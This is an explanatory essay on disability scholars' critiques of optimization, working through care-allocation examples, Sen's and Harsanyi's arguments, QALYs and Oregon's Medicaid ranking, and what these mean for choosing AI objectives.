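# Disability critiques of optimization and the design of AI objectives

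## What disability critics object to in optimization

Disability scholars and activists who criticize optimization argue that systems built to get the most output, speed or total benefit from limited resources give less to people who depend on others, need more time or recover slowly. Bradley Ledgerwood, an Arkansas man with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of paid care a week based on a nurse's assessment. When the state began using a formula to set the hours, he got 32, although his condition had not changed (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, 2020).

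The critics draw on a protest movement of the 1970s and on disability studies, the academic field that developed alongside it. Their argument matters for artificial intelligence because someone has to choose an AI system's objective. If that objective is flawed, a more capable system will reproduce the flaw more reliably.

### The parts of an objective

Suppose an agency has 30 hours of paid care a week to divide between two people, Ana and Ben. Each has 40 weekly tasks that they cannot do alone, such as washing, dressing and eating. An hour of help is enough for two of Ana's tasks but only one of Ben's, because he moves more slowly.

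An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to make as large or as small as possible. Here it is the number of completed tasks. A *constraint* is a limit that every acceptable answer must stay within, in this case the 30 hours. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want to know. The agency cannot watch Ben all week, so it might use the hours of paid help he received last year as a measure of his need. If his mother did half the work unpaid, that measure will capture only half his need.

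The *aggregation rule* turns many people's gains and losses into one ranking of outcomes. The most common rule is a sum. If Ana gets h of the 30 hours, she and Ben complete 2h + (30 − h) = 30 + h tasks, so every hour the agency moves from Ben to Ana adds one task. To maximize the sum, the agency should keep moving hours until Ana has 20, enough to complete all 40 of her tasks. A *floor*, meaning a minimum that every person must receive before the agency maximizes anything else, changes this allocation. So does *leximin*, which ranks outcomes by the worst-off person, then by the second worst-off, and so on.

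| Rule | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Ana's tasks | Ben's tasks | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Floor of 15 tasks each, then largest sum | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Leximin | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Ben can end up with ten hours even if nobody at the agency dislikes him or makes a mistake about him.

A program that learns from examples has the same parts, though they are harder to see. Training typically lowers the average error over the examples, where error is the distance between the program's outputs and labels that stand in for the truth. The objective is meant to represent the *alignment target*, which is what people want an AI system to pursue or respect, such as human preferences, welfare, or a written set of principles. Somebody still has to translate that target into a quantity, and they face all the choices that the agency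 faced.

### Ideas from disability studies

The *medical model*, a name given by its critics, treats disability as a defect in the person, for medicine to correct. The *social model* treats disability as the result of barriers in surroundings and institutions. Its founding text, *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), is by two British organizations, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) and the Disability Alliance, and records their meeting in November 1975. In it, the Union says that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". On this view, an impairment is a fact about a body, and disability is the exclusion that others add to it. Scholars usually credit the later label "social model" to the sociologist Mike Oliver, writing in 1983.

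A designer's model of disability determines what the software looks for. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) examines how one might build AI tools for making healthcare decisions and reviewing benefit claims. Under the medical model, a tool searches a person's records for diagnoses and impairments. Under the social model, it searches for functional limits and barriers in the environment, and under a relational model, for the support the person needs. The same records can therefore yield three different proxies for need.

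The social model has critics among disabled scholars too. Kafer (2013), in *Feminist, Queer, Crip*, points out that no change in architecture stops a joint from aching, and that a politics focused only on barriers has little to offer people with chronic pain or fatigue. She proposes a "political/relational" model, which still attends to barriers but leaves room for wanting treatment. Kafer also says she has no wish to become more disabled than she already is. The disability critique is therefore compatible with an objective that gives weight to better health. Its objection is to treating a life without that improvement as worth less.

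Critics call that last step *ableism*, meaning the treatment of non-disabled bodies and minds as the standard and of lives that depart from it as worth less. The term came out of activism and has no single author. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper, et al., 2019) defines it more narrowly, as discrimination in favor of non-disabled people or against disabled people. The broader sense is more useful here because disability status was not an input to the calculation that left Ben with ten hours.

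The best-known account of where the standard came from is the literary scholar Lennard Davis's *Enforcing Normalcy* (1995), which traces the rise of the idea of the normal in western Europe and the United States. Davis restated the argument in a later essay, *Disability, Normality, and Power* (2016). English speakers began to use "normal" in its present sense only around 1840; until then the word meant "perpendicular". Earlier artists measured bodies against an ideal, such as a painted Venus, that no living person could match, so everyone fell short. A norm, by contrast, includes most people and leaves a minority outside it.

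Davis treats Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, as the central figure. Astronomers located a star by averaging many imperfect sightings and treating the spread around the average as error. Quetelet applied the same method to people. *Notes on the History of Normality* (Grue and Heiberg, 2006) recounts that he found an average of 40 inches in the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers and attributed departures from it to faulty measurement or individual deviation. His "average man" became a model of beauty and virtue. Francis Galton, the Englishman who coined the word "eugenics" for the improvement of human stock, could not accept that an exceptionally able man was an error of nature. He ranked people instead, dividing the distribution curve into quarters with the prized trait at the top.

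Optimization has inherited both habits, and they cause different harms. A system trained to lower its average error tends to work best where it has the most data, and worse for people far from the middle. A system built to raise a score, whether of health, speed or output, ranks people by it. Davis's history doesn't fully support the objection, though, because the fact that eugenicists shaped a statistical tool does not show how its use today affects anyone. He also overreaches when he writes that all phenomena conform to a bell curve. Need for care does not, since most people need none and a few need it around the clock.

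*Crip time* means the different and often longer time that disabled people need, and the demand that schedules adjust to it. ("Crip" is a slur that activists have reclaimed.) The phrase began as a wry remark about events that start late, and the scholars Irving Zola and Carol Gill used it in print without defining it. In Kafer's widely quoted line, crip time "bends the clock to meet disabled bodies and minds". She also lists what makes people late. Some causes are bodily, such as a slower gait, but many are not, such as an attendant who is running behind, a broken wheelchair, or a bus driver who won't stop. Anyone who times disabled people and records the result as their speed is therefore counting delays caused by other people and broken equipment as the disabled person's own slowness.

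*Six Ways of Looking at Crip Time* (Samuels, 2017) added an account of the losses that crip time involves. Samuels writes about grief time, broken time and sick time, and describes a hip injury after which she needed six months of physical therapy and never again walked as far as before. She also notes the odd way employees accrue sick leave, perhaps one hour for every eight, twenty or forty worked, on the assumption that nobody falls ill too often. Her essay warns against treating crip time as a simple request for extensions, because no employer or hospital can set a timetable in advance for a body that relapses. Later work, including *Crip Temporalities*, a journal issue edited by Samuels and Freeman (2021), has applied the idea to university employment and the ethics of pace.

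*Interdependence* is the view that everyone relies on others, so reliance is normal and not a failure. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay built a theory of justice around dependency in the 1990s, and the activist Mia Mingus made interdependence a watchword of the disability justice movement around 2010. UPIAS and the Disability Alliance had already agreed in 1975 on the principle that disabled people should take control of their own lives "with the advice and help of others". Dow (2026), a writer with cerebral palsy who has had her own apartment for six years, uses "independent" in the same way, to mean that she decides what she eats and when she rests, which she can do because paid assistants come to help. Massachusetts cut her overnight assistance hours this spring, a loss that would not show up in a measure of independence that counted only unaided tasks.

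### Three claims and what would test them

Critics of optimization often run together three claims that call for different remedies.

The *data claim* is that systems treat disabled people badly because the data behind them are wrong or leave disabled people out. There is good evidence for it. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which AI models failed to recognize white canes in images or to transcribe stuttered speech, along with several projects to collect better data. Brown and colleagues report that a judge in Idaho found that the state had developed its budget tool for disabled people's home services from a small and unrepresentative data set. Researchers can test the claim by correcting the data, keeping the objective the same, and measuring whether the system still treats disabled people worse. If it does so even with accurate and representative data, something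 else is causing the difference.

According to the *objective claim*, the goal itself gives disabled people less than their needs warrant, even with perfect data. The comparison is with need because a smaller share does not wrong someone who needs less. Ben's ten hours prove that this can happen. To test whether it happens in a real system, one would hold the data fixed, change the objective or the aggregation rule, and see whether the hours change.

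The objective claim can also fail. Suppose the agency scores each person's first 20 tasks, the ones that get them out of bed, washed and fed, at three times the value of the rest. Maximizing the total now gives Ana 10 hours and Ben 20, the same division as leximin, although the same rule shortchanged Ben before. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on the particular objective, and largely on how the designers score a benefit, rather than on maximizing as such. Newman-Griffis and colleagues support this qualified version of the claim. They argue that bias enters when designers formulate the problem, through choices that each look harmless. Their systems are hypothetical, however, so they show how bias can enter but not how often it does.

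Idaho's tool seems to have had both kinds of fault. Program managers could raise an assigned budget only to protect a person's "health and safety", a phrase the state did not define. A larger and fairer database would not have changed that rule, and someone who wanted extra hours to keep a job or see friends would probably still have been refused.

The *refusal claim* is that some decisions should not be optimized at all. Williams makes this claim about medical care in *On Being an Outlier*, arguing that clean data cannot make a eugenicist question acceptable. On a mild reading, people have certain entitlements that no gain to others can justify violating, and a designer can write these in as constraints, such as Ben's floor of 15 tasks. On a severe reading, people should not be scored for such purposes at all, so no constraint can answer the objection.

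Evidence can strengthen or weaken the refusal claim but won't settle it, because part of the claim concerns what people owe one another. The claim is stronger if designers keep repairing an objective and the harm keeps returning by another route, or if being scored does harm whatever the score. It is weaker if disabled people help write an objective and accept its results, or if the alternative, usually an official's discretion, treats them worse. Newman-Griffis and colleagues argue against the severe reading, saying that ableism is not an unavoidable product of using AI in decisions and that designers can choose otherwise.

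### The argument from scarcity

Defenders of optimization start from the limited budget. University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* describes a country unprepared for an aging population, home care aides who say they end up working unpaid hours, and states looking for ways to contain costs and allocate what they have. Almost everyone in line for home care is disabled or frail, so an hour given to someone who could manage without it usually comes from another disabled person who couldn't. Refusing to calculate doesn't end the shortage, and states still have to decide who gets the available hours.

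A formula is also arguably fairer, because it gives the same answer to the same facts, while two nurses may judge the same person differently. A claimant's lawyer can also check the formula if the state discloses it. The federal Medicaid agency apparently saw some merit in this argument. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that the agency told Arkansas it would not approve "professional discretion" as a way of setting hours.

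Critics can answer that the budget is also a decision. With 60 hours a week, Ana and Ben would both have everything they need, and the aggregation rule would no longer matter. KFF Health News' *Trump's Cuts to Medicaid Threaten Services That Help Disabled People* describes a case in Iowa, where the insurer that manages Sam Walker's Medicaid benefits planned to cut his home care by about $3,200 a month and told a judge that it was following state officials' direction. Improving the formula can't address such a cut, because the formula takes the total as given. But with any budget below 60 hours, someone still has to decide how to divide the hours.

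Scarcity makes waste a wrong done to disabled people, but it doesn't follow that the agency should maximize the sum. All three divisions in the table use the full 30 hours, and in each the agency could give Ben more only by taking something from Ana, or the reverse, so none of them wastes anything. A rule against waste excludes idle aides and hours that help nobody, but it is no reason to prefer ten hours for Ben over twenty. That preference requires a further premise, that a larger total is better no matter who goes short.

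## Maximizing a total: why people who gain less per unit are given less

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked that premise in a lecture at Stanford University in May 1979. His target was utilitarianism, whose followers judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's *utility*, meaning happiness or the satisfaction of desires. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagines dividing a fixed income between two people, one of whom is disabled and gets half the utility that the other gets from any given income. The division with the largest sum gives the disabled person less money. He is then "doubly worse off", since he gets less out of the same income and has less income too. (Sen's word for him is "cripple", which is of its time. He calls the other man a "pleasure-wizard".)

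Suppose a planner has 100 units of income to divide between A, who is disabled, and B, who isn't. A's utility from a units is ½√a, and B's utility from b units is √b. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. To maximize the sum, the planner compares *marginal utilities*, the gains from one more unit, which are 1/(4√a) for A and 1/(2√b) for B. As long as B's is higher, moving income from A to B raises the total. The total is highest when the two are equal, so √b = 2√a, or b = 4a, which gives A 20 units and B 80.

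So A, who gets half as much utility as B from any income, receives a quarter as much income. Sen (1974), in *Rawls Versus Bentham*, had already proved the general result: if returns diminish and one person's welfare is a fixed fraction of another's at every income, maximizing the total always gives that person less. With square-root utility, the gap grows quickly as the fraction falls. If A got a tenth of B's utility from any income, A would receive about 1 unit in 100.

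Other aggregation rules divide the same income differently. A planner who maximizes the product of the two utilities, ½√a × √b = ½√(ab), gives each person 50 units. The ½ doesn't affect the split because it shrinks every possible product by the same proportion, so the shares would still be equal if A got a hundredth of B's utility from the same income. Under leximin, the planner raises the worse-off person's utility until the two are equal. That requires ½√a = √b, so A gets 80 units and B gets 20.

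*Priority weighting* falls between the sum and leximin. The planner still adds up gains, but gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. A mild version maximizes the sum of the square roots of the utilities, and a stronger one minimizes the sum of their reciprocals.

| Rule | A's income | B's income | A's utility | B's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 20 | 80 | 2.24 | 8.94 | 11.18 |
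| Mild priority (square roots) | 39 | 61 | 3.11 | 7.83 | 10.94 |
| Largest product | 50 | 50 | 3.54 | 7.07 | 10.61 |
| Strong priority (reciprocals) | 61 | 39 | 3.92 | 6.22 | 10.13 |
| Leximin | 80 | 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

An even split lowers the total by about 5%, and leximin lowers it by 20%. Mild priority still leaves A with less income than B, so a designer who promises "some extra weight for the worse off" has not promised A much.

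### When the disabled person gains more

Sen's result requires that A gain less than the other person from the next unit of income, at least when their incomes are equal. Having less total utility is not enough. Sen accepts that a disabled person might well gain more at that point, and that even a utilitarian would then give him the larger share, but he objects that nothing guarantees this.

The result reverses if A gets just as much out of income as B does, but only after paying a fixed extra cost c, perhaps for taxis because the buses have steps. A's utility is then √(a − c), or zero until the cost is covered. Marginal utilities are equal when a − c = b. If c is 20, A gets 60 units and B gets 40, and each has 40 to live on. Every rule in the table recommends this division.

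In *Distributive Justice and Disability* (2006), the legal scholar Mark Stein defends utilitarianism against the objection that it gives less to disabled people who would benefit less. He argues that egalitarian theories help disabled people either too little or too much, whereas utilitarians put resources where they do the most good. His main point is that resources can often cure or ease a disability, and the person may then gain a great deal. He thinks critics have exaggerated how often disabled people would benefit less. Where they really would, he doesn't find it unfair to give them less.

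Whether a disabled person gains more or less per unit than a nondisabled person depends on what the planner is dividing. Someone who can't walk gains far more from a powered wheelchair than someone who can, but less from a ticket to a theater with no ramp.

On the social model, the ½ may not be a fact about A's body, and Stein says utilitarianism can accommodate such a view to some extent. In this example it can accommodate much of it. Suppose A gets only half the benefit of income because shops and offices have steps, and the planner can replace the steps with ramps for k units. A's utility then becomes √a, and the planner splits the remaining 100 − k evenly. If k is 10, the total rises from 11.18 to 13.42. Anyone maximizing the sum should pay for the ramps as long as they cost less than 37.5 units. Sen's result therefore assumes a planner who can hand out income but can't change how much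 A benefits from it.

However, Stein's reply gets weaker as needs get larger. If the fixed cost c is above 50, maximizing the sum gives A nothing instead of the bigger share. At c = 60, giving 80 to A and 20 to B yields a utility of 4.47 each, or 8.94 in total, while giving everything to B yields 10. Leximin and maximizing the product would both still choose 80 and 20.

A person can also have both disadvantages, an extra cost and half the benefit from whatever is left, so that A's utility is ½√(a − c). Maximizing the sum then never gives A more than 36 units, and it gives A nothing once c passes 20. The utilitarian case is good for people with moderate needs and large gains, but much less reassuring for someone who needs costly support around the clock and will improve only a little.

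### Harsanyi's defense of the sum

The economist John Harsanyi defended maximizing the sum on principle. In a passage that Sen quotes, he claims that only utilitarians avoid "unfair discrimination" between equally urgent needs of different people, because they count a given gain the same whoever receives it. He thought that the *maximin* principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, discriminates against better-off people by putting the worst-off person first. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975), he objects that it would override the legitimate needs of anyone with any good fortune, including reasonably good health. The table illustrates his objection, since B loses 4.47 units of utility and A gains 2.24 in moving from the largest sum to leximin.

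Harsanyi also had a formal argument, in which someone chooses the division without knowing whether they will be A or B, with an equal chance of each. A rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which here is half of ½√a plus half of √b, so the best choice is again 20 and 80. A theorem he published in 1955 shows that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both rank risky prospects according to the standard axioms of rational choice, and if society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

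Sen answers in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) that the utilities in such a theorem are constructed to represent choices between gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. A chooser who dreads turning out to be A might rank gambles by the logarithm of welfare. Maximizing a sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing a product, so this chooser would pick 50 and 50 and still satisfy the axioms. The economist John Weymark also pressed this objection. Greaves summarizes it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), writing that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of these utilities, but he did nothing to connect them with well-being.

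The objection seems right about the theorem. A utilitarian can still hold, as a moral view, that equal gains in well-being deserve equal weight, but the mathematics doesn't require anyone to give A 20 units.

### How much priority is too much

In 1973 Sen proposed the *Weak Equity Axiom*, which requires that A get more income than B if A would be worse off than B whenever they had the same income. A year later, he softened "more" to "no less". In the original example, the split that maximizes the sum fails both versions, and so does the split under mild priority. The even split that maximizes the product satisfies only the 1974 version.

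*Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (Gilardone, 2011) describes the axiom as an attempted compromise between Rawls and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. The axiom was still too strong, because it puts the disadvantaged person's claim above that of the person who would gain more, however large the difference in gains. The philosopher James Griffin criticized it in 1978, and Sen, in a note to his lecture, calls the critique of its exacting form "telling". Suppose A gets a hundredth of B's utility from any income. Even the softer form entitles A to 50 units, which would raise A's utility by 0.07 and lower B's by 2.93 compared with giving B everything.

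Sen could give this up and keep his argument. A utilitarian counts only the size of the gain, so believing that being worse off also counts for something is enough to reject maximizing the total.

Leximin has the same problem on a larger scale. Sen points out that it ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above 4 and 1, because it looks first at the worse-off person's level. He proved that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, a rule that gives a worse-off person priority over any one better-off person must also give that person priority over any number of better-off people. Suppose three people have utilities of 1, 10 and 10. Under the one-to-one rule, lowering the third person to 5 to raise the first to 1.1 is an improvement, because the second is unaffected. Lowering the second person to 5 to raise the first to 1.2 is then also an improvement. Together, the two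 changes take 5 from each of two people so that one can gain 0.2, and further steps of the same kind could extend the losses to a billion others.

Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum*, calls a related difficulty the problem of insatiable entitlements. He is criticizing the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that a society must raise everyone to a threshold of basic capabilities before it pursues anything else. Some people will never reach the threshold whatever anyone spends, but another hospital or research project might always help them slightly, so meeting their claim can use up all of a society's resources. Leximin has the same fault in the example if A gets a tenth of B's utility from the same income. A receives 99 of the 100 units, and both end up with a utility of about 1, whereas an even split would have given A 0.71 and B 7.07.

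This is a serious objection to absolute priority, though it doesn't apply to the original case, where A gets half of what B does and an even split lowers the total by 5%. Priority weighting handles both cases better because the sizes of gains and the number of people affected still count. Kelleher's *Efficiency and Equity in Health* gives a case where priority weighting only breaks a tie. Doctors can raise one group's health scores from 0.3 to 0.5 or an equally large group's from 0.8 to 1.0. Someone maximizing the total would have no reason to prefer either, while many people think the sicker group should come first. If the planner adds the square roots of the scores, the first improvement counts for 0.16 and the second for 0.11.

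Setting the weights is the hard part. Kelleher finds no consensus on how to build fairness into such calculations, and suggests that economists might do better to rank policies by the total alone and explicitly leave it to policymakers to depart from the ranking. That works only if someone with the authority to depart from the ranking reviews it.

### A contented person who cannot get around

Every rule so far relies on utilities, which can mislead about disability in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* reports good evidence that disabled people are happier, and value their lives more, than others assume. If so, the premise that A has less utility in total will often be false, which weakens A's claim under rules that depend on levels of utility.

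Sen anticipated this. He imagines that his disabled man is no worse off than anyone else in utility, because he has a jolly disposition, or because he has low aspirations and his heart leaps at every rainbow. Suppose A's cheerfulness adds 5 to the original utility, making it ½√a + 5. Maximizing the sum still gives A 20 units, because the extra 5 doesn't depend on income. Leximin, which gave A 80 before, now gives A 36, although A can't move about any better.

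Rawls's own theory doesn't help either. It compares people by their *primary goods*, such as income, rights and opportunities, rather than by their utility, so someone who has the same goods as everyone else gets nothing extra for being disabled. Sen concludes that all these measures leave out *basic capabilities*, which are the things a person is able to do, such as move about, eat enough, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. On this view, A's claim to a wheelchair rests on being unable to get around, regardless of how happy A is.

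Sen admits that weighing one capability against another is a serious problem, and that the weights will depend on the society. A better measure also doesn't settle how to combine different people's gains. Sen points out that one could use an index of capabilities the way utilitarians use utility, by favoring whoever gains most on it. If a unit of spending improved A's mobility half as much as it improved that of someone with a milder impairment, A would again get less.

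### When "maximize total human welfare" inherits the problem

An AI system told to maximize total human welfare would reproduce Sen's result if it divided a scarce resource among people, some of whom gained less from each additional unit, and added up their gains on a common scale. Maximizing average welfare would give the same result, since dividing by a fixed number of people doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. Scarcity matters because it makes A and B compete, as they would if the system assigned therapists' hours or decided which users' problems engineers should fix first. B loses nothing when a chatbot answers A's question using almost no resources.

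Its designers could easily produce a worse result than the one in Sen's example. A got 20 units there only because B's gains diminished with each additional unit. If each person's gain per unit stays constant, as it did for each task Ana and Ben completed, A's welfare is ½a and B's is b, and the total is largest when B gets all 100 units.

A stronger optimizer may also leave A with less than a weak one would. The even split loses only 5% of the total, and an official working by rule of thumb might settle on it without noticing the loss. A system that searches every division will find the one that recovers the 5%, which requires taking 30 units from A.

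The system also acts on measured gains, which can differ from real ones. Suppose A benefits as much as B, with a utility of √a, but the system's proxy records only half that utility, perhaps because A answers questions slowly and the session times out. The system will again give 20 to A and 80 to B. True total welfare is then 13.42, whereas an even split would have produced 14.14. Stein and Harsanyi should object to this as strongly as Sen, since it fails by the utilitarian's own standard. Better data can fix this problem, unlike the one in Sen's original case.

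The result also depends on what the system can change. A system that can only divide the income will treat A's ½ as fixed, but if it could propose ramps, removing a barrier might raise the total more than any division of income.

Designers might reply that their welfare scores already allow for fairness, because a unit of A's income scores higher when A is worse off, and so maximizing the sum would not harm A. But Sen noticed that utility in this sense no longer describes how anyone's life is going. Whoever sets the scale has decided whose claims matter most before the system adds anything up, and the scores reflect that decision.

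## Putting a number on a year of life

Health economists have built scales of this kind since the 1970s. Their usual unit is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a health score where full health is 1 and death is 0. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the British health service on what to pay for, compares treatments by their cost per QALY.

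### From survey answers to a price

Analysts start with a *health state*, a short description of what someone can do and how they feel. One common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers then ask people how good or bad it would be to live in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a spinal cord injury scored at 0.4. Researchers can arrive at such a number in several ways.

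In a *standard gamble*, the respondent imagines choosing between living with the injury permanently and having an operation that will either restore full health or kill them. The interviewer varies the chance of success until the respondent can't decide. If that happens at 40%, life with the injury scores 0.4, because full health scores 1, death scores 0, and an operation with a 40% chance of success therefore has an average score of 0.4.

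A *time trade-off* replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. Someone who thinks four years in full health would be as good as ten years with the injury scores life with the injury at 4/10, or 0.4. In a *person trade-off*, the respondent decides for other people, for example by choosing between an extra year of life for 100 healthy people and an extra year for a larger number of people with the injury. If the respondent finds the two options equally good when the larger group has 250 people, the score is 100/250, or 0.4.

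A score of 0.4 for life with an injury is a drastic judgment, because a respondent who means it would accept a 60% risk of dying in surgery to avoid living that way. Different methods also tend to give different scores for the same state, partly because people who dislike risk turn down gambles, which raises standard-gamble scores.

Most agencies base the score for each health state on the general public's views. Patients use the questionnaire only to report which state they are in. Britain's original EQ-5D scores came from interviews with about 3,400 residents. Supporters of asking the public argue that taxpayers fund the care and any of them could need it. Critics respond that many people have no idea what living with a particular disability is like, or are prejudiced about it.

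If the injured person will live another 30 years, saving their life produces 0.4 × 30 = 12 QALYs, while saving someone who will live 30 years in full health produces 30. An agency willing to pay $50,000 per QALY would spend up to $600,000 to save the first person and $1.5 million to save the second. Sen's disabled man lost out because he got less from an income, whereas here the person's survival counts for less.

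The World Health Organization and the World Bank have used the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), which, unlike the QALY, counts health lost rather than health gained. The injury takes away 0.6 of each year, so 30 years with it amount to 18 DALYs. Saving the injured person prevents the loss of 30 years to death but leaves 18 lost to disability, for a net gain of 12, the same result as with QALYs.

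Some health states score below zero because respondents judged them worse than being dead. In the original British scoring, the worst state on the questionnaire got about −0.59. Ten more years in that state would count as −5.9 QALYs, so an agency maximizing total QALYs would treat giving someone those years as a harm, even if the treatment were free and the person badly wanted to live.

### Oregon's list

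Oregon tried to use this kind of arithmetic to decide which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Under a plan the legislature adopted in 1989, the state would extend Medicaid to everyone below the poverty line and pay for the expansion by ranking treatments and funding only those above a cutoff. Officials paired conditions with treatments, surveyed about 1,000 residents by telephone to score the resulting health states, and produced a draft ranking in 1990 based on cost and benefit.

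The draft ranked capping teeth above removing an appendix, although untreated appendicitis can kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that hundreds of caps cost as much as one appendectomy, and their small benefits added up. For example, if an appendectomy saves 20 QALYs and costs as much as 300 caps, the caps provide more benefit for the same money once each is worth 0.07 of a QALY, or about 25 days of full health.

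The state's commissioners then sorted the treatments into broad categories and moved some of them by hand, but the survey scores still influenced the order. Congress had passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990. Oregon needed federal permission for its plan, and in August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it. He wrote that the plan "in substantial part values the life of a person with a disability less" than that of a person without one. Oregon removed the quality-of-life scores, and the Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993. The program began in 1994.

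The list had two separate faults, though people often treat them as a single failure of QALYs. Tooth caps came out ahead because the officials added up small benefits to many people and compared the total with a large benefit to one. That would have happened even if every score had been right and nobody involved had been disabled. Sullivan objected to the scores themselves, which came mostly from people guessing about lives they had not lived. Removing the scores answered his objection but did not settle how to weigh many small benefits against a life.

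His refusal was an administrative decision, not a court ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that American courts were reluctant to treat rationing policies as discrimination, because they accepted that someone has to set priorities. The refusal also made poor Oregonians without insurance, some of them disabled, wait longer for coverage.

### Double jeopardy

The British philosopher John Harris made the best-known version of the disability objection, called the *double jeopardy* objection, in a 1987 article, *QALYfying the Value of Life*. He argued that someone who becomes disabled has already suffered one misfortune, and that a health service inflicts a second because of the first if it gives that person lower priority for lifesaving treatment on the grounds that their remaining years score less. Harris thought that people who want to go on living all have an equal claim to be saved,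 however long or healthy their remaining lives, because each of them stands to lose everything. He did not object to using QALYs to choose between two treatments for the same patient.

The objection is easiest to see over whole lifetimes. Suppose A has had the spinal injury since birth and B has always been healthy. Both are 40, either could live another 30 years, and a hospital can save only one. A has had 16 QALYs so far and B has had 40.

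| Who is saved | A's lifetime QALYs | B's lifetime QALYs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 16 | 70 | 86 |
| A | 28 | 40 | 68 |

Maximizing the total saves B, while leximin saves A, who is worse off either way. So someone who accepts the score of 0.4 could still think that A should come first, and could use the score to argue for it.

The philosopher Peter Singer and three colleagues, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson, defended QALYs in 1995 with a version of Harsanyi's chooser, who doesn't know whether they will be A or B. The chooser has a 50% chance of survival whichever patient the hospital saves, but the survivor will be in better health if it saves B. The chooser can therefore expect 15 QALYs from a rule of saving B and 6 from a rule of saving A. Harris replied in the same journal that a life of lower quality is not less worth saving.

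The argument from Singer and his colleagues is strongest when the rule leaves everyone's chance of survival unchanged. But if the hospital can save either one healthy person or two people with the injury, a QALY maximizer saves the one, since 30 QALYs is more than 24. Someone who might be any of the three and accepts this rule is choosing a one-in-three chance of survival over a two-in-three chance. That is rational for a person who sincerely scores the injury at 0.4, but for anyone who scores it above 0.5, the same reasoning favors saving the two. The defense therefore depends on the score and can't be used to show that the score is right.

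Defenders also point out that QALYs often favor disabled people, who have more room to improve. A treatment that raises the injured person's score from 0.4 to 0.7 for 30 years produces 9 QALYs, and nobody in full health could gain as much. This is Stein's argument applied to medicine. It is a good argument for treatments that relieve a disability, but it doesn't help someone who needs a lifesaving operation that will leave the disability as it is.

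Agencies usually score treatments, not individual patients. A wheelchair user with pneumonia gets the same antibiotics as anyone else, at least outside emergencies such as pandemic triage. This makes Harris's hospital less typical than it looks, but the problem remains for treatments whose users are mostly disabled. Suppose a drug gives ten more years to people with a muscle-wasting disease whose quality of life is scored at 0.4. It produces 4 QALYs per patient, so an agency that pays up to $50,000 per QALY would pay up to $200,000 for it, compared with $500,000 for the same ten years in full health.

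The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), an American legal advocacy group, argues in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) reduce coverage of the treatments that disabled people disproportionately rely on. It argues that the reduction is larger for people with more severe disabilities.

Ignoring disability entirely isn't a good answer either. If an impairment makes a treatment useless for someone, giving them the treatment wastes it and may harm them. The philosopher Dan Brock, who worked on the question for decades, eventually called it "a deep and unresolved problem".

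### Asking the people who live it

If so much depends on the score, it matters whether the public gets it right. For *The disability paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger asked disabled people about their own quality of life. They conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 people, using set topics but with room to follow up on answers. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. The paradox is that many people rated their lives this highly when most outsiders would think such lives undesirable.

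The figure shows that people with serious disabilities often have good lives. It doesn't show that disability makes no difference, since nearly half the respondents rated their lives lower, and a percentage from one group of disabled people can't show how they would have answered without their disabilities.

Other researchers have made that comparison, with mixed results. In 2005 the psychologist Jason Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 kidney dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar backgrounds, and prompted them to record their moods over a week. The patients were in about as good a mood as the healthy group, who had expected dialysis to make people much unhappier. But in 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used German and British household surveys to follow people from before they became disabled, and found that their satisfaction with life dropped substantially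 and recovered little. The first study measured momentary mood in dialysis patients, while the second measured life satisfaction across many conditions. Outsiders probably exaggerate the loss of well-being, but many people do experience one.

Defenders of the public's scores reply that disabled people have adapted. Brock argued that someone who has adjusted to an injury may be less able to judge its burdens and may overestimate how good life with it is. He also took quality of life to include autonomy, accomplishments and a reasonable range of opportunities as well as happiness. On that view, every respondent who reported a good quality of life could be right about being happy but wrong about the rest. Disability advocates have reason to take this point seriously, because Sen's cheerful man has a claim to a wheelchair only if something besides happiness matters.

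Adaptation covers several different processes. A person who has learned to transfer from a bed to a wheelchair, found work that suits them and taken up a new sport has a better life than they had in the first month after the injury. Members of the public who picture only that first month will leave out these changes, and their scores will be inaccurate. A person who has forgotten what it was like to be free of pain is a more troubling case. Brock's reply is convincing only for people like this, and researchers would have to find out how many there are before anyone could use the reply to dismiss everyone else's answers.

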